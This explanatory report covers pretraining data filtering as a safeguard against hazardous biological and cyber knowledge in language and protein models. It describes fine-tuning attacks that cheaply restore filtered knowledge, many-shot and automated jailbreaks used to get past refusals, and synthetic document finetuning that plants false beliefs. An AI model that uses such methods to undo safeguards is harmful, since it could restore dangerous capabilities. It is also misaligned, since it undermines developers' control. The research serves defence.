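If a developer filters hazardous text out of the training data, the model never trains on it, so the developer has nothing to remove afterwards. The hard part is finding that text, because pretraining datasets are far too large for people to read. A developer who discovers a mistake in the filter also has to retrain the model from the start.

### Building a filter

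O'Brien and colleagues give the fullest public account of the procedure in *Deep Ignorance*, published in August 2025 and revised in February 2026. They used scientific papers gathered by the makers of the WMDP-Bio test as examples of what to remove and what to keep. The filter was meant to remove text like the 24,453 papers on the hazardous side of biology and keep text like the 66,360 papers on biology in general.

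Examples are easier to supply than a definition, but they can be too narrow. Nearly all the examples here were research papers, but the same facts can appear in a lecture or an exam. The researchers therefore had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles. They also added about 75,000 web pages that a larger model had labelled.

Searching text for fixed words takes almost no computation, so the next step was to build a keyword list. A language model read 15,231 of the hazardous papers and picked out technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary writing. The researchers dropped terms that were too common in general biology, which left 6,178. The filter flagged every document that contained at least two of these terms, which came to 8.42% of the pretraining documents, or about 35 million out of 410 million. The rest went straight into the training data.

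A keyword search cannot distinguish a laboratory method from a newspaper story about the pandemic, so the researchers trained a classifier, a small language model that estimates the probability that a document belongs to the hazardous subject. The classifier takes much more computation per page than a keyword search, but it only processes documents that the keyword search flagged. The whole filter added less than 1% to the computation needed to train the model.

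The developer then sets a threshold, the probability above which the filter discards a document. O'Brien and colleagues chose a very cautious threshold, discarding a document if their classifier gave any passage in it more than about a 1% chance of being hazardous.

Finally, the developer trains a model from scratch on the remaining data. To measure the filter's effect, researchers also train an otherwise identical model on the unfiltered data. In one version, Kyle O'Brien's group replaced the discarded documents with ones that the keywords had flagged but the classifier had cleared, so that the model still trained on about as much science. O'Brien, who led the filtering work, has since called this choice subtle but important, because it prevented most of the damage to the model's knowledge of harmless biology.

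### What slips through and what gets lost

A filter can miss hazardous text or discard useful text, and reducing one error usually increases the other. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a developer has 10 trillion tokens and that 0.1% of them, or 10 billion, are hazardous. A filter that catches 95% of the hazardous text leaves 500 million tokens of it in the training data. If the same filter wrongly discards 5% of the harmless text, the developer also loses about 500 billion useful tokens, more than fifty for every hazardous token caught. In general,

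$$\text{missed} = N h (1 - r) \qquad \text{wasted} = N (1 - h) f$$

where $N$ is the total number of tokens and $h$ is the hazardous share. The filter catches a share $r$ of the hazardous text and wrongly discards a share $f$ of the harmless text.

Lowering the threshold raises both $r$ and $f$. In the illustration, catching 99% of the hazardous tokens would leave only 100 million. But if this doubled the share of harmless text discarded, the developer would lose a trillion useful tokens.

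The 500 million tokens missed by a filter that catches 95% of hazardous text outnumber the 305 million that O'Brien's group used in their largest attempt to teach the knowledge back. Such scattered text probably teaches a model less than a curated collection does, but a filter with a high catch rate can still leave a lot to learn from.

The keyword list in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the hazardous documents in a labelled test set. But only 58% of the documents it flagged were hazardous, and only 44% when the test included web pages. That percentage is probably much lower for real training data, because more than a third of the test documents were hazardous and the share on the web must be far smaller.

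The classifier also made odd mistakes. It discarded, for example, a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament cut short by the pandemic, a report on oil prices, and a programmer's question about making software hard to reverse-engineer. O'Brien and colleagues published their code but kept the discarded documents private, which was sensible because the complete set would have given an attacker ready-made training data.

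O'Brien and colleagues say in their blog post that they were surprised by how little the filtering mistakes mattered. The keyword list removed nearly a tenth of the training data, yet scores on most general tests barely changed. They concluded that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much.

Their tests may have missed some of the damage. They used school and college biology questions to check that useful knowledge survived, but left out virology and medical genetics because these overlap too much with the hazardous subject. The filter also discarded ordinary medical research, such as a review of whether infections play a role in Crohn's disease. A hospital researcher could notice gaps that a student revising for an exam might not.

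### What the filtered models knew

The models in *Deep Ignorance* have 6.9 billion weights. Each was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then, in a final stage, on another 50 billion tokens that contained more science. The researchers compared two filters. The strong filter discarded every document the keywords flagged, including 9.36% of documents in the final stage. The weak filter did the same with the web text, but in the final stage it kept flagged documents that the classifier cleared, so it discarded only 4.96%.

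| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice without the easily guessed questions | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| Hazardous biology, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

With the answer options hidden, both filtered models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. On the multiple-choice version, they beat guessing by about half as much as the unfiltered model did, perhaps because the answer options contained hints or because the filter let some real knowledge through.

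Filtering did no clear harm to the general scores, apart from a loss of almost two points on MMLU with the strong filter. The weak filter appears to have improved the average, but almost all of the gain came from one reading test. Differences of a point or two between such models probably mean little.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back. They fine-tuned the filtered models on two passes through the same 24,453 papers that had defined the subject, using 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The exam questions came from these papers, so an attacker could hardly have found better training data for this exam. Scores rose, but according to the blog post they remained noticeably below the unfiltered model's. A model protected by circuit breaking returned to the unfiltered model's score after a little of this training.

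The researchers also fine-tuned the models on encyclopedia articles unrelated to biology. The filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not change, while circuit breaking soon stopped working. This is good evidence that the knowledge was missing from the filtered models rather than hidden.

A more successful attack altered the filtered models' internal numbers while they processed a question, which raised their multiple-choice scores by a surprising amount. It failed when the answer options were hidden, so it may only have made the models better at guessing.

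In all of these comparisons, the unfiltered model had learned fairly little. To save money, the researchers stopped training it once it passed 50% on the ordinary version of the exam. Filtering may be less effective for a model that learns more from each page.

### What an attack costs

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) cite *Deep Ignorance* as showing that up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, or 305 million tokens, recover the performance lost to filtering. They estimate that a 10,000-step run costs about $50 and conclude that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100.

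Maiwald and colleagues' price is about right. O'Brien and colleagues report 17 hours on two chips, which could cover either one run or all four. Maiwald and colleagues assume it covers all four, which gives 8.5 chip-hours per run. They round this up to 10 and assume a price of $5 per chip-hour.

As a check, training on 305 million tokens should take about 1/1,800 of the 15,600 chip-hours used for pretraining, or 8.7 chip-hours. One run therefore cost roughly $43.

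Maiwald and colleagues treat the end of O'Brien and colleagues' test as the point of recovery, but the filtered models were still behind the unfiltered one when that test stopped at 10,000 steps. Full recovery would take more steps than that. On the published evidence, spending $50 would restore only part of the lost knowledge.

This correction doesn't help a defender much. Even if full recovery took ten times as much training, the computing would cost only about $430. Maiwald and colleagues note that their price estimate applies only if the attacker already has a suitable dataset, and O'Brien's group also expects data to be the main obstacle. How well filtering protects an open-weight model therefore depends mostly on how hard it is to collect the missing text again. The experiment could not measure that difficulty because the researchers already had the text.

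### A smaller effect at Anthropic

Anthropic published its own test of filtering, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), in the same month as *Deep Ignorance*. The researchers removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained models from scratch on the rest. Filtering lowered the score on questions about hazardous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing gives 25%. The models did not get significantly worse at general knowledge, science, code or prose, and the results for mathematics were noisy.

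Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33% reduction because they count only the part of the score above guessing, which fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. This measure is reasonable, but a reader who sees only the percentage may not realise that the score fell by 2.9 points and that two-thirds of the margin over guessing remained.

The study is more informative about how to choose a filter. Chen and colleagues compared six ways of recognising hazardous text, including a simple list of names. The most expensive method used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's large models, to judge documents against a written policy. It scored highest on test documents, at 0.96 out of a possible 1. A much smaller model, fine-tuned for the task, scored 0.94.

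Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole collection, so the researchers tried a two-step filter that combined Sonnet with the small model. A model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on hazardous questions than one trained with no filter.

This may be because language models wrote all the test documents, as answers to exam questions, and real web pages look different. Chen and colleagues also suggest that the line between harmful and harmless text is too subtle to describe in a short instruction, so a classifier does better if it learns from examples. Either way, a classifier's score on test documents is weak evidence that the filter will work. Training a model on the filtered data and then questioning it is a more reliable check. Chen and colleagues used only the small model for their main result and left fine-tuning attacks to later work.

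### Filtering single tokens

A hazardous sentence can appear in an otherwise harmless document. In 2019 Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI found that their model GPT-2 had learned some French from English web pages, a few of which quoted French phrases. A filter that works on whole documents must either keep a hazardous passage or discard the harmless text around it too.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a hazardous subject and tried to preserve the neighbouring subject of biology. Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

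They needed a label for every token, and there were too many to label by hand. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many with a recognisable meaning. They found 600 features related to medicine and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated a medical feature more weakly, so that it could cover the whole phrase "insert the catheter" and not just the last word.

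This process was too slow for the full training data, so Rathi and Radford used the labels to train a small classifier. It uses the text on both sides of a token, because "virus" may refer to a disease or to a computer program. They then tried leaving medical tokens visible without training the language model to predict them, but replacing the tokens with a blank marker worked better.

With token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering slowed the learning of medicine more in larger models.

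The figure of 7,000 is less exact than it looks. Rathi and Radford followed a standard recipe in which training data grows in proportion to model size, which implies that their smallest model used about 1/870 of the largest one's computation. They presumably reached 7,000 by extending a trend line well past the smallest model. The advantage over document filtering is large enough that it would remain even if the estimate were off by a good deal.

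An attacker would not need 7,000 times as much work, either. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models on medical papers until each predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered model. The token-filtered model needed about 13 times as much text as a model treated with RMU, the unlearning method from 2024. The document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much, a much smaller advantage over unlearning than O'Brien's group found. This may be partly because Rathi and Radford measured how well a model predicts text, while O'Brien's group used exam questions. A model can probably pick up the vocabulary and style of medical papers long before it learns the facts.

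The filtered models also did badly in medicine, scoring around chance on two exams. Their scores in other subjects held up, apart from a slight loss in biology with token filtering. When asked common health questions, the token-filtered models gave answers such as one that began "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria", and another model rated their answers about ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's.

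A model that knows nothing about a subject might also be unable to recognise questions about it, and so fail to refuse them. Rathi and Radford tested this by training models to decline medical questions and answer everything else. The model with blanked-out tokens declined new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without declining more of the other questions. It could recognise the subject without knowing its contents. The document-filtered model declined harmless requests almost as often as medical ones.

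Token filtering still depends on good labels. When the researchers flipped some labels at random, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold and training a larger model. The filter then removes nearly all of the forget domain, and the larger model can learn the other subjects from what remains. But this takes a lot of computation and makes the model worse at everything else.

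Rathi and Radford warn that filtering, which worked better on the larger models in their study, might work less well on models that are larger still. A sufficiently capable model could learn a subject from the few passages the filter misses, or from a few examples that a user supplies. Nobody has published a test of this at the size of a leading model. One such model, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion weights (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), about 1,500 times as many as the largest model in the study.

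Filtering also leaves the same gap in the model's knowledge for every user, which is why Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls it "a blunt instrument". Rathi and Radford think a developer could serve trusted users without a second full training run by training a copy of the filtered model on the removed text. An attacker would try the same thing, but without the developer's store of removed text.

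### Filters in released models

Most large developers say little about their filters. OpenAI states that it reused its earlier filters for gpt-oss, but *Deep Ignorance* notes that no leading developer, including OpenAI, had published how much data it removed or how it judged success. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, says in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that the companies keep quiet to protect trade secrets and avoid copyright trouble.

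OpenAI may have had less encouraging results than EleutherAI. O'Brien said in 2025 that his group's results and Anthropic's were hard to reconcile with negative results from OpenAI. He did not describe OpenAI's results, so his remark is only a reason for caution.

Anthropic became less keen on filtering. Early in 2026 Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse there, said that removing only text directly about chemical and biological weapons had a fairly small effect on what models could do. Removing enough to make a real difference would probably have taken out a broad range of chemistry and biology and made the models much less useful to scientists. Wei also expected filtering to matter less as models learn to do their own research. The company preferred to screen conversations with classifiers, which it can do because it does not release its models' weights.

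Wei gave no figures. O'Brien replied that outsiders needed to know how carefully Anthropic had filtered, what it had replaced the removed text with, and which tests it had used. But the explanation is consistent with the small effect that Chen and colleagues found. It also points to a weakness in the studies with more promising results, which mostly tested whether models could recall facts or predict text rather than whether they could help with a real task.

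Filtering may also work better for some kinds of ability than others. O'Brien and colleagues examined small models that another group had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. The filtered models were only slightly harder to fine-tune into harmful behaviour than the unfiltered ones, and a few examples of such behaviour in a prompt induced it more easily. The researchers suggest that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents, but not for general tendencies that need no special knowledge. Hacking probably falls in between, because it takes both specific knowledge of software flaws and ordinary programming skill.

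Moonshot's experience with Kimi K3.1 Pro fits this idea. Constantin reports that the company claims the model rivals the best American ones at coding. Removing cyberattack material raised its failure rate on Moonshot's hacking test from 9.5% to 19%, but it still succeeded about four times out of five.

The result is weak evidence about filtering before pretraining, because K3.1 Pro started from the already trained Kimi K3. Moonshot was in a similar position to the physicists who stopped publishing on fission in 1940, after their rivals had read the earlier papers.

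### O'Brien's second thoughts

By autumn 2026 O'Brien was worried that companies were treating filtering as a robust solution. He wrote that filtering alone is insufficient for open-weight models, because attackers can fine-tune a model on the missing material or supply it in a prompt. He feared that his own work had "painted a too rosy picture". He still stood by the experiments, but he thought the paper should have emphasized more how filtering fails when an attacker has the weights.

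O'Brien had also changed his mind about one of the paper's arguments. *Deep Ignorance* had suggested in a footnote that a model with a search tool would add little to the danger, because a person could use the same tool directly. A year later, AI agents that ran his experiments around the clock were helping him a great deal, even though he was an experienced programmer. Similarly, a capable model could be very useful to an attacker who already has the hazardous documents.

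O'Brien expected aggressive filtering to work for a while and then fail as models improved. He wanted open-weight developers to invest in models that cannot learn or reason about a hazardous subject even when given text about it. He thought building them would require new science, not just more of the known techniques.

Some readers doubted that companies were making the mistake O'Brien described. One had seen little from open-weight developers about filtering and asked which companies he meant. The AI Security Institute has noted, however, that some of these developers cite filtering to justify a release. Another reader argued that the concern was misplaced because companies that advertise filtering tend to release poor models. O'Brien pointed to Kimi K3.1 Pro, which he considered too capable to dismiss. He called its reduction in hacking scores weak and complained that the headlines did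 not convey this. A third reader had become more optimistic about filtering.

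## Filtering biological models and restricting the data itself

Filtering protects an open-weight language model only as long as the removed text is hard for attackers to collect. Some AI models for biology learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of text, and biologists have long shared such sequences in public databases. Attackers can usually download the sequences a developer left out and train the model on them.

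### What a biological model learns

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. Biologists give each of the 20 common kinds its own letter, so they can write a protein as a string of letters. To train a protein language model, developers hide some of the letters in each string, and the model learns to fill them in from the rest. A genome model learns in a similar way from the four letters of DNA, usually by predicting the next letter.

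To fill in the letters well, a model must learn patterns left by evolution. Some positions hardly vary among related proteins, often because a change there would break the protein. Others tend to change together because they touch when the chain folds. A trained model can therefore help predict a protein's shape or estimate the effect of a mutation, and some models can write new sequences. Drug designers want these abilities, but the abilities are dual-use. In *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*, Johns Hopkins University biosecurity researcher Pannu (2025) told Congress that someone could use a model that designs harmless viruses for gene therapy to design a more dangerous one.

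Developers typically release these models with open weights. AISI notes that the models are smaller than leading language models, which makes them easier to share and modify. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* counts 1,196 biological models released since September 2024. Developers made 253 of them by fine-tuning an existing model, most often one from the ESM-2 family.

Developers of open biological models rely mainly on leaving data out of training, because monitoring and add-on safety filters do not remain effective after open release. Filtering biological sequences is simpler than filtering text because public databases record which organism each sequence came from. A developer can remove viral sequences by label instead of using a classifier to assess millions of web pages.

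Evo 2, a genome model with up to 40 billion weights, is one of two well-known models that use this safeguard. According to Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as people, animals and plants. They wanted to avoid spreading the ability to design viruses that cause human disease. The developers reported that Evo 2 predicted the excluded kinds of genome less accurately than the genomes of viruses that infect bacteria, and that it did poorly at predicting the effects of mutations in human viruses.

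The developers of the protein model ESM3-open filtered its training data to exclude sequences found only in viruses and any sequence from the pathogens and toxins that the US government lists as most dangerous. They also stopped the model from following prompts about viruses and toxins. They reported that it became much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins and hardly worse for other proteins.

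Black and colleagues then checked whether the safeguard on Evo 2 would last. They fine-tuned the model on public genomes of human-infecting viruses and tested it on viruses outside its training data. Its predictions improved, though on one test the improvement over a control model was not statistically significant. On another test, where guessing scores 0.5, the fine-tuned model scored about 0.6 and a specialised tool scored 0.8. Wei, Siegel and Henderson reached a similar conclusion in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*.

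Nobody has an unfiltered Evo 2 to compare with these results, so it is unclear whether the fine-tuned model regained nearly everything that filtering removed or only a small part of it. Maiwald and colleagues point out this gap, although Maiwald also co-wrote the Evo 2 study.

### Models trained with and without viruses

In October 2026 Maiwald's team, which included researchers from AISI and the University of Oxford, published a study that supplies the missing comparison. They trained protein models from scratch with the ESM-2 design, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights. At each size they trained one model on all the data and others on filtered data. The filters were nested, so each one in this list removed everything the previous one did and more:

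1. proteins from viruses that infect people;
2. proteins from viruses that infect any eukaryote;
3. proteins from all viruses;
4. proteins from all viruses, plus closely related proteins from other organisms.

To save money, they tried only the last two filters on the largest model.

The first test was to fill in hidden amino acids. Filtered models did worse on viral proteins at every model size. For the model with 650 million weights, the broadest filter raised the average error by 0.161 on a logarithmic scale. Since $e^{-0.161} \approx 0.85$, the filtered model typically gave the correct amino acid about 15% less probability than the unfiltered model did. The narrowest filter removed 0.11% of the training sequences, compared with 4.8% for the broadest, but still lowered that probability by about 10%.

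In the second test, the models ranked mutations by their likely effects, and the researchers compared the rankings with laboratory measurements. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no relationship. In the third test, the models had to identify amino acids that lie far apart in the chain but touch in the folded protein.

The table shows how removing viral proteins changed results on the last two tests. It also gives the cost of the computing needed to bring a filtered model back to the unfiltered model's level on the first test. Maiwald and colleagues give the cost for the largest model, and the other costs were calculated by applying the same rate to their computing figures.

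| Weights | Mutation ranking, viral proteins | Contacts, viral proteins | Price of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | no clear change | no clear fall | under $0.15 |
| 35 million | no clear change | no clear fall | under $0.15 |
| 150 million | no clear change | −1.6 points | $1–1.50 |
| 650 million | −0.07 | −1.7 points | $13–15 |
| 3 billion | −0.12 | −2.8 points | $47–79 |

On proteins from other organisms, filtering changed almost nothing. The largest filtered model even became slightly better at finding contacts, by 0.6 points.

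The filter had more effect on larger models because the unfiltered models improved more with size. Between the smallest and the largest size, the unfiltered model's correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196, while the filtered model's rose by 0.071. That is 36% as much, though the share could be anywhere from 13% to 60%. On non-viral proteins, the filtered models gained 99% as much as the unfiltered ones. Rathi and Radford also found that filtering had more effect on larger language models.

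These are modest losses from a low starting point. Judging from the study's figures, even the largest unfiltered model reached a correlation of only about 0.26 on one set of viral mutations. Maiwald and colleagues acknowledge that ESM-2 models do relatively poorly on viral proteins, so filtering might remove more from a stronger model. One group of viruses accounted for most of the loss on the first two tests, so the averages may overstate how much filtering worsens predictions for other viruses.

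### Undoing the filter for $80

Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored the lost performance at every model size. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one leading AI chip. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, that is at most about 0.4% of the computation used in the model's original training. The fine-tuned model became slightly worse on non-viral proteins, but this loss was far smaller than the gain on viral ones.

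Maiwald and colleagues had guessed that larger models would need less data to recover, because they learn more from each example. Larger models did learn faster, but they also had more to regain, so they needed more data in total. The researchers suggest that this need for data could become an obstacle for much larger models.

That would take a very large model. If the price of repair grew with the square of a model's size, which is faster than it rose between the study's three largest models, a protein model with 40 billion weights (the size of the largest Evo 2) would cost about $14,000 to repair. That price might deter a hobbyist, but not a funded group.

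The exact numbers are tentative. The team used one model design and trained each model only once, so chance may explain some of the differences between sizes. They trained the models for less time than the original ESM-2, and the effect of filtering was still growing when they stopped. On the other hand, they tried only one kind of attack, and others may take fewer resources. All three tests measure how accurately a model makes predictions about proteins, and no benchmark yet links such scores to the ability to cause harm.

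The $80 estimate leaves out the work of finding and preparing the data, which is reasonable for protein models because most of the relevant sequences are public. The attacker also needs some skill, but the amount required is falling. In Righetti, Lukosiute and Black's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, an AI engineer with no background in biology used a coding agent to repeat the main result on Evo 2 in a weekend. The three think the present danger from Evo 2 is low, because other public models already do better on some of the tasks that matter for misuse.

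Developers could also keep the model itself private. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) tests whether coding agents can recreate such tools from limited public information. If they can, keeping a model private will give little protection unless its training data is also hard to get.

### Guarding new data instead

Data can cost far more than training a model on it. Righetti and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, took about $1 million of computing in 2021 and might take $50,000 on 2026 hardware. The public collection of protein structures it was trained on took decades of laboratory work and about $12 billion. An attacker who couldn't download such a collection would struggle to create one.

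*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, February 2026) therefore proposes controlling data before AI developers can get it. The proposal sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, whose names imitate laboratory safety levels, though the two systems are unrelated.

| Level | Data covered, in broad terms | Who gets access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | Anyone |
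| 1 | Sequences and structures from viruses that infect eukaryotes | Users whose activity the provider logs and monitors |
| 2 | Measured traits, such as which hosts a virus can infect, for viruses that might cause pandemics in animals | Users with a verified identity |
| 3 | Measured traits, such as how easily a virus spreads, for viruses likely to infect people | Users with approval for a particular project |
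| 4 | Evidence that altered forms of potential pandemic viruses are more dangerous than natural ones | Users who pass screening in advance |

For the top two levels, scientists would work in a trusted research environment, where they send their code to a secure computer that holds the data and get back only checked results. Health researchers already study patient records this way, for example through OpenSAFELY in England, but such systems have not yet hosted large AI training runs.

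A new Pathogen Data Board would write the rules. Scientists would classify their own data before collecting it, using a simple tool if possible, and a committee would review the decision by a guaranteed deadline. The rules would bind private companies as well as scientists with government grants, and anyone could appeal to an independent body.

Like the rules for Restricted Data, the controls would apply from the moment information exists, whoever produces it. But they would cover a much narrower subject, give qualified researchers access, and lapse for a pathogen causing a serious outbreak.

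The proposal covers only newly created data, so it would not restrict the already public sequences that Maiwald's team used to repair their models. Its value depends on whether the most dangerous abilities require data that nobody has collected yet, particularly measurements that link a virus's genes to its behaviour.

Bloomfield and colleagues present this as an assumption and admit that some models already estimate from sequences alone how well viruses will fare. They write that the levels will need revision if models can work out a virus's behaviour from such public data. Righetti and colleagues think data may be a strong bottleneck, but they say real uncertainty remains. They add that AI agents might assemble new datasets from results scattered across published articles.

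The October study gives the proposal some support. When the researchers removed only some groups of viruses, the models became worse mainly at those groups. They had not learned enough from other viruses to fill the gap, so controlling the data on one group might work without harming research on the rest. But further training on measured mutations in non-viral proteins restored between a third and almost two-thirds of the performance on viral mutations that the largest model had lost through filtering. Maiwald and Black also co-wrote the proposal, so the evidence for it does not yet come from independent groups.

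Clear rules would also show attackers which measurements matter, much as the wartime censors' telegram drew attention to uranium. The damage is probably small, since according to Pannu the levels draw on lists of worrying experiments that governments have already published.

### Objections and responses in 2026

The best-developed open-science objection concerns outbreaks. A University of Virginia author asks in *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) how the proposal's levels would have worked in January 2020. Scientists shared the first genome of the new virus openly on 10 January, and vaccine makers were using such data before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of the early laboratory work would probably have belonged in level 3 or 4. The proposal would lift restrictions during an outbreak, but a panel would have had to act before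 anyone knew how serious this one was.

The genome would have started in level 1, so even the first step could have involved some delay. The author still calls the proposal thoughtful and asks for a faster exception rather than no controls. One fix could be to release the data automatically when a new human disease appears and let the panel restrict it later. This would sometimes release data that should have stayed restricted, and nobody could take it back.

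Another worry is that committees will be slow or arbitrary. Bloomfield and colleagues report that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) committees controlling access to human genetic data can take months to answer a request, and that scientists find some of their decisions hard to understand or appeal. The proposal includes deadlines and appeals to prevent this. Secure computing is also expensive, so small laboratories would need public money to take part.

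Supporters reply that scientists already accept limits on access to patients' genetic and health records. They also expect the restrictions to affect little data, about 1% by the estimate in *Bioinfohazards*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode with Pannu. Pannu told Axios, in *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), that legitimate researchers should have access to such data but that nobody should post it where downloads are anonymous. Axios reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework, but Bloomfield and colleagues write that the researchers endorsed data controls in general, at a conference in 2025.

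The US government has not adopted the levels. In December 2025 Pannu asked Congress to have the White House science office draw up a framework for biological data, and also backed a bill to create a national "Web of Biological Data" with tiers of access. Pannu said that some developers were already leaving out viral data but that no government-backed panel had told them which data mattered.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued in July 2026, mainly concerns laboratory experiments. It bars federal funding for work that makes pathogens more dangerous. For borderline projects, researchers must write a risk-reduction plan, which can include limits on sharing information. The policy generally does not restrict purely computational research, including software that designs new biological agents, unless a country or organisation of concern is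 involved. The White House science office is to convene a group to monitor developments in AI and biology.

In November the White House issued a policy requiring recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, who check both the customer and the sequence. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), the policy binds suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily the developers of biological AI models. This screening could still stop someone who has obtained a dangerous design from a repaired model. The same report mentions a Senate bill on biological datasets, but it aims to make the data ready for AI.

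The US government is also gathering its scientific data for AI through a programme called the Genesis Mission. EBRC (2026), an American engineering biology consortium, argued in an April memo that this makes access controls more urgent, because a combined collection gives attackers a single target and records that are harmless separately may reveal something dangerous together. The consortium also argued that tiered access would make it safe to open more data.

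Some major scientific institutions are releasing more viral data. SIB's *Epidemic preparedness boost with new AI-generated knowledge on virus proteins* announces the first predicted structures for nearly 7,800 viral proteins. The Swiss institute and its partners, including Google DeepMind, also published models of how proteins interact in 2,800 human-infecting viruses and their relatives. They made both openly available to help researchers prepare for epidemics. Under the proposal, new structures from such viruses would be level 1 or higher.

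## Training a model on false versions of dangerous knowledge

Developers who train a model on decoy data hope that anyone who gets past its refusals will trust a wrong answer instead of noticing that information is missing. Researchers have tried using decoys both to overwrite what a finished model already knows and to fill the gap that a filter left, with very different results.

### A cake baked at 450 degrees

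The usual method is synthetic document finetuning, which Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic described in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*. One of their examples is about baking cakes. Most recipes call for an oven at 350°F and butter at room temperature. The researchers wanted a model to believe that the right temperature is 450°F and that the butter should be frozen. They worked in four steps:

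1. They wrote a detailed description of a world in which the false advice is correct.
2. A language model summarised the description as a set of key facts. For each fact, it listed kinds of document that might mention it, such as textbooks or news articles.
3. The language model planned and wrote many different documents of each kind, then revised them to make them more realistic and consistent.
4. The researchers fine-tuned the target model on about 40,000 of these documents, as if they were ordinary pretraining text.

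The model learns the false temperature much as it learned the true one, by predicting text in which the claim is true. The documents contain no instructions to lie or play a part.

Consistency seems to matter a great deal. At first the researchers thought the revision in step 3 greatly strengthened the false belief. They later found that, because of a bug, the language model had written its first drafts without seeing the description from step 1, so some drafts contradicted it. Once they fixed the bug, revision helped only modestly.

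Wang and colleagues say that a model believes a claim if it behaves consistently with the claim in a wide range of situations. They leave open whether models have beliefs in any deeper sense. They mainly tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, using two kinds of multiple-choice question and an open question. In a fourth and harder test, they showed the model both the true and the false account and asked which was more likely to be right. The model tended to reject the false account more often when it was less plausible. For example, a model trained to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance used the false law to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when shown both versions.

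High scores on such tests prove little by themselves. An independent researcher later repeated the method with a false claim about whether honey spoils. For comparison, the researcher took a model without the special training and told it to pretend that the claim was true. This model scored 100% on all four tests.

### Four dangerous topics

Wang and colleagues also tried the method on four harmful topics: a poison, an illegal drug, a petrol bomb and breaking into a high-security laboratory. The trained models still refused direct requests. To get past the refusals, the researchers used a prompt containing 400 examples of an assistant answering harmful questions. The models then almost always gave the false instructions. In a second attack, a program searched for a string of text that would make the models comply, and whenever this worked, the models gave a false answer.

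This small trial covered four topics, one small model and two ways of getting around the model's refusals. Wang and colleagues did not try to recover the true knowledge by fine-tuning, though they recommended doing so as a stricter test. Deeb and Roger had already found that a simpler form of overwriting fails under fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues also left open whether users could expose the falsehoods by comparing the model's answers.

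The training may also have weakened the models' refusals. The automated attack worked on the trained models but not on the original. On a standard test of resistance to harmful requests, the score fell from 0.96 to 0.90, which means failures rose from 4% to 10% if the score is the share of requests the model resisted. This could cancel some of the benefit, because the decoys covered only four topics and models that refuse less might give true information on other dangerous topics.

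Wang and colleagues published one of their false recipes, for a petrol bomb made from orange juice, baking soda and crushed mint. It would not fool many people, since even a novice might notice that it contains no petrol. In Operation Merlin, by contrast, the CIA started from a working copy of a real design, and its laboratory checked whether specialists would notice the sabotage. Wang and colleagues did not test their decoys this way, so although their trial shows that a model will repeat a falsehood, it does not show whether an attacker would believe it.

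### False biology papers in the training data

O'Brien and colleagues tried decoys on a much larger scale in *Deep Ignorance*. They had already trained models on filtered data, and they expected false information to make the missing knowledge harder to restore. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, another Anthropic model, rewrite their collection of hazardous biology papers in two ways.

The researchers wanted the subtle version to look plausible to a non-expert. It replaced numbers, technical terms and names with wrong ones, some of them invented, but left common knowledge unchanged. The blatant version, which they wanted to be close to nonsense, kept the subject of each paragraph but replaced the information about it with vocabulary from school lessons on the parts of a cell. For example, a subtle decoy about hollandaise might give the wrong fat and temperature, while a blatant one might describe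 hollandaise as a kind of saucepan.

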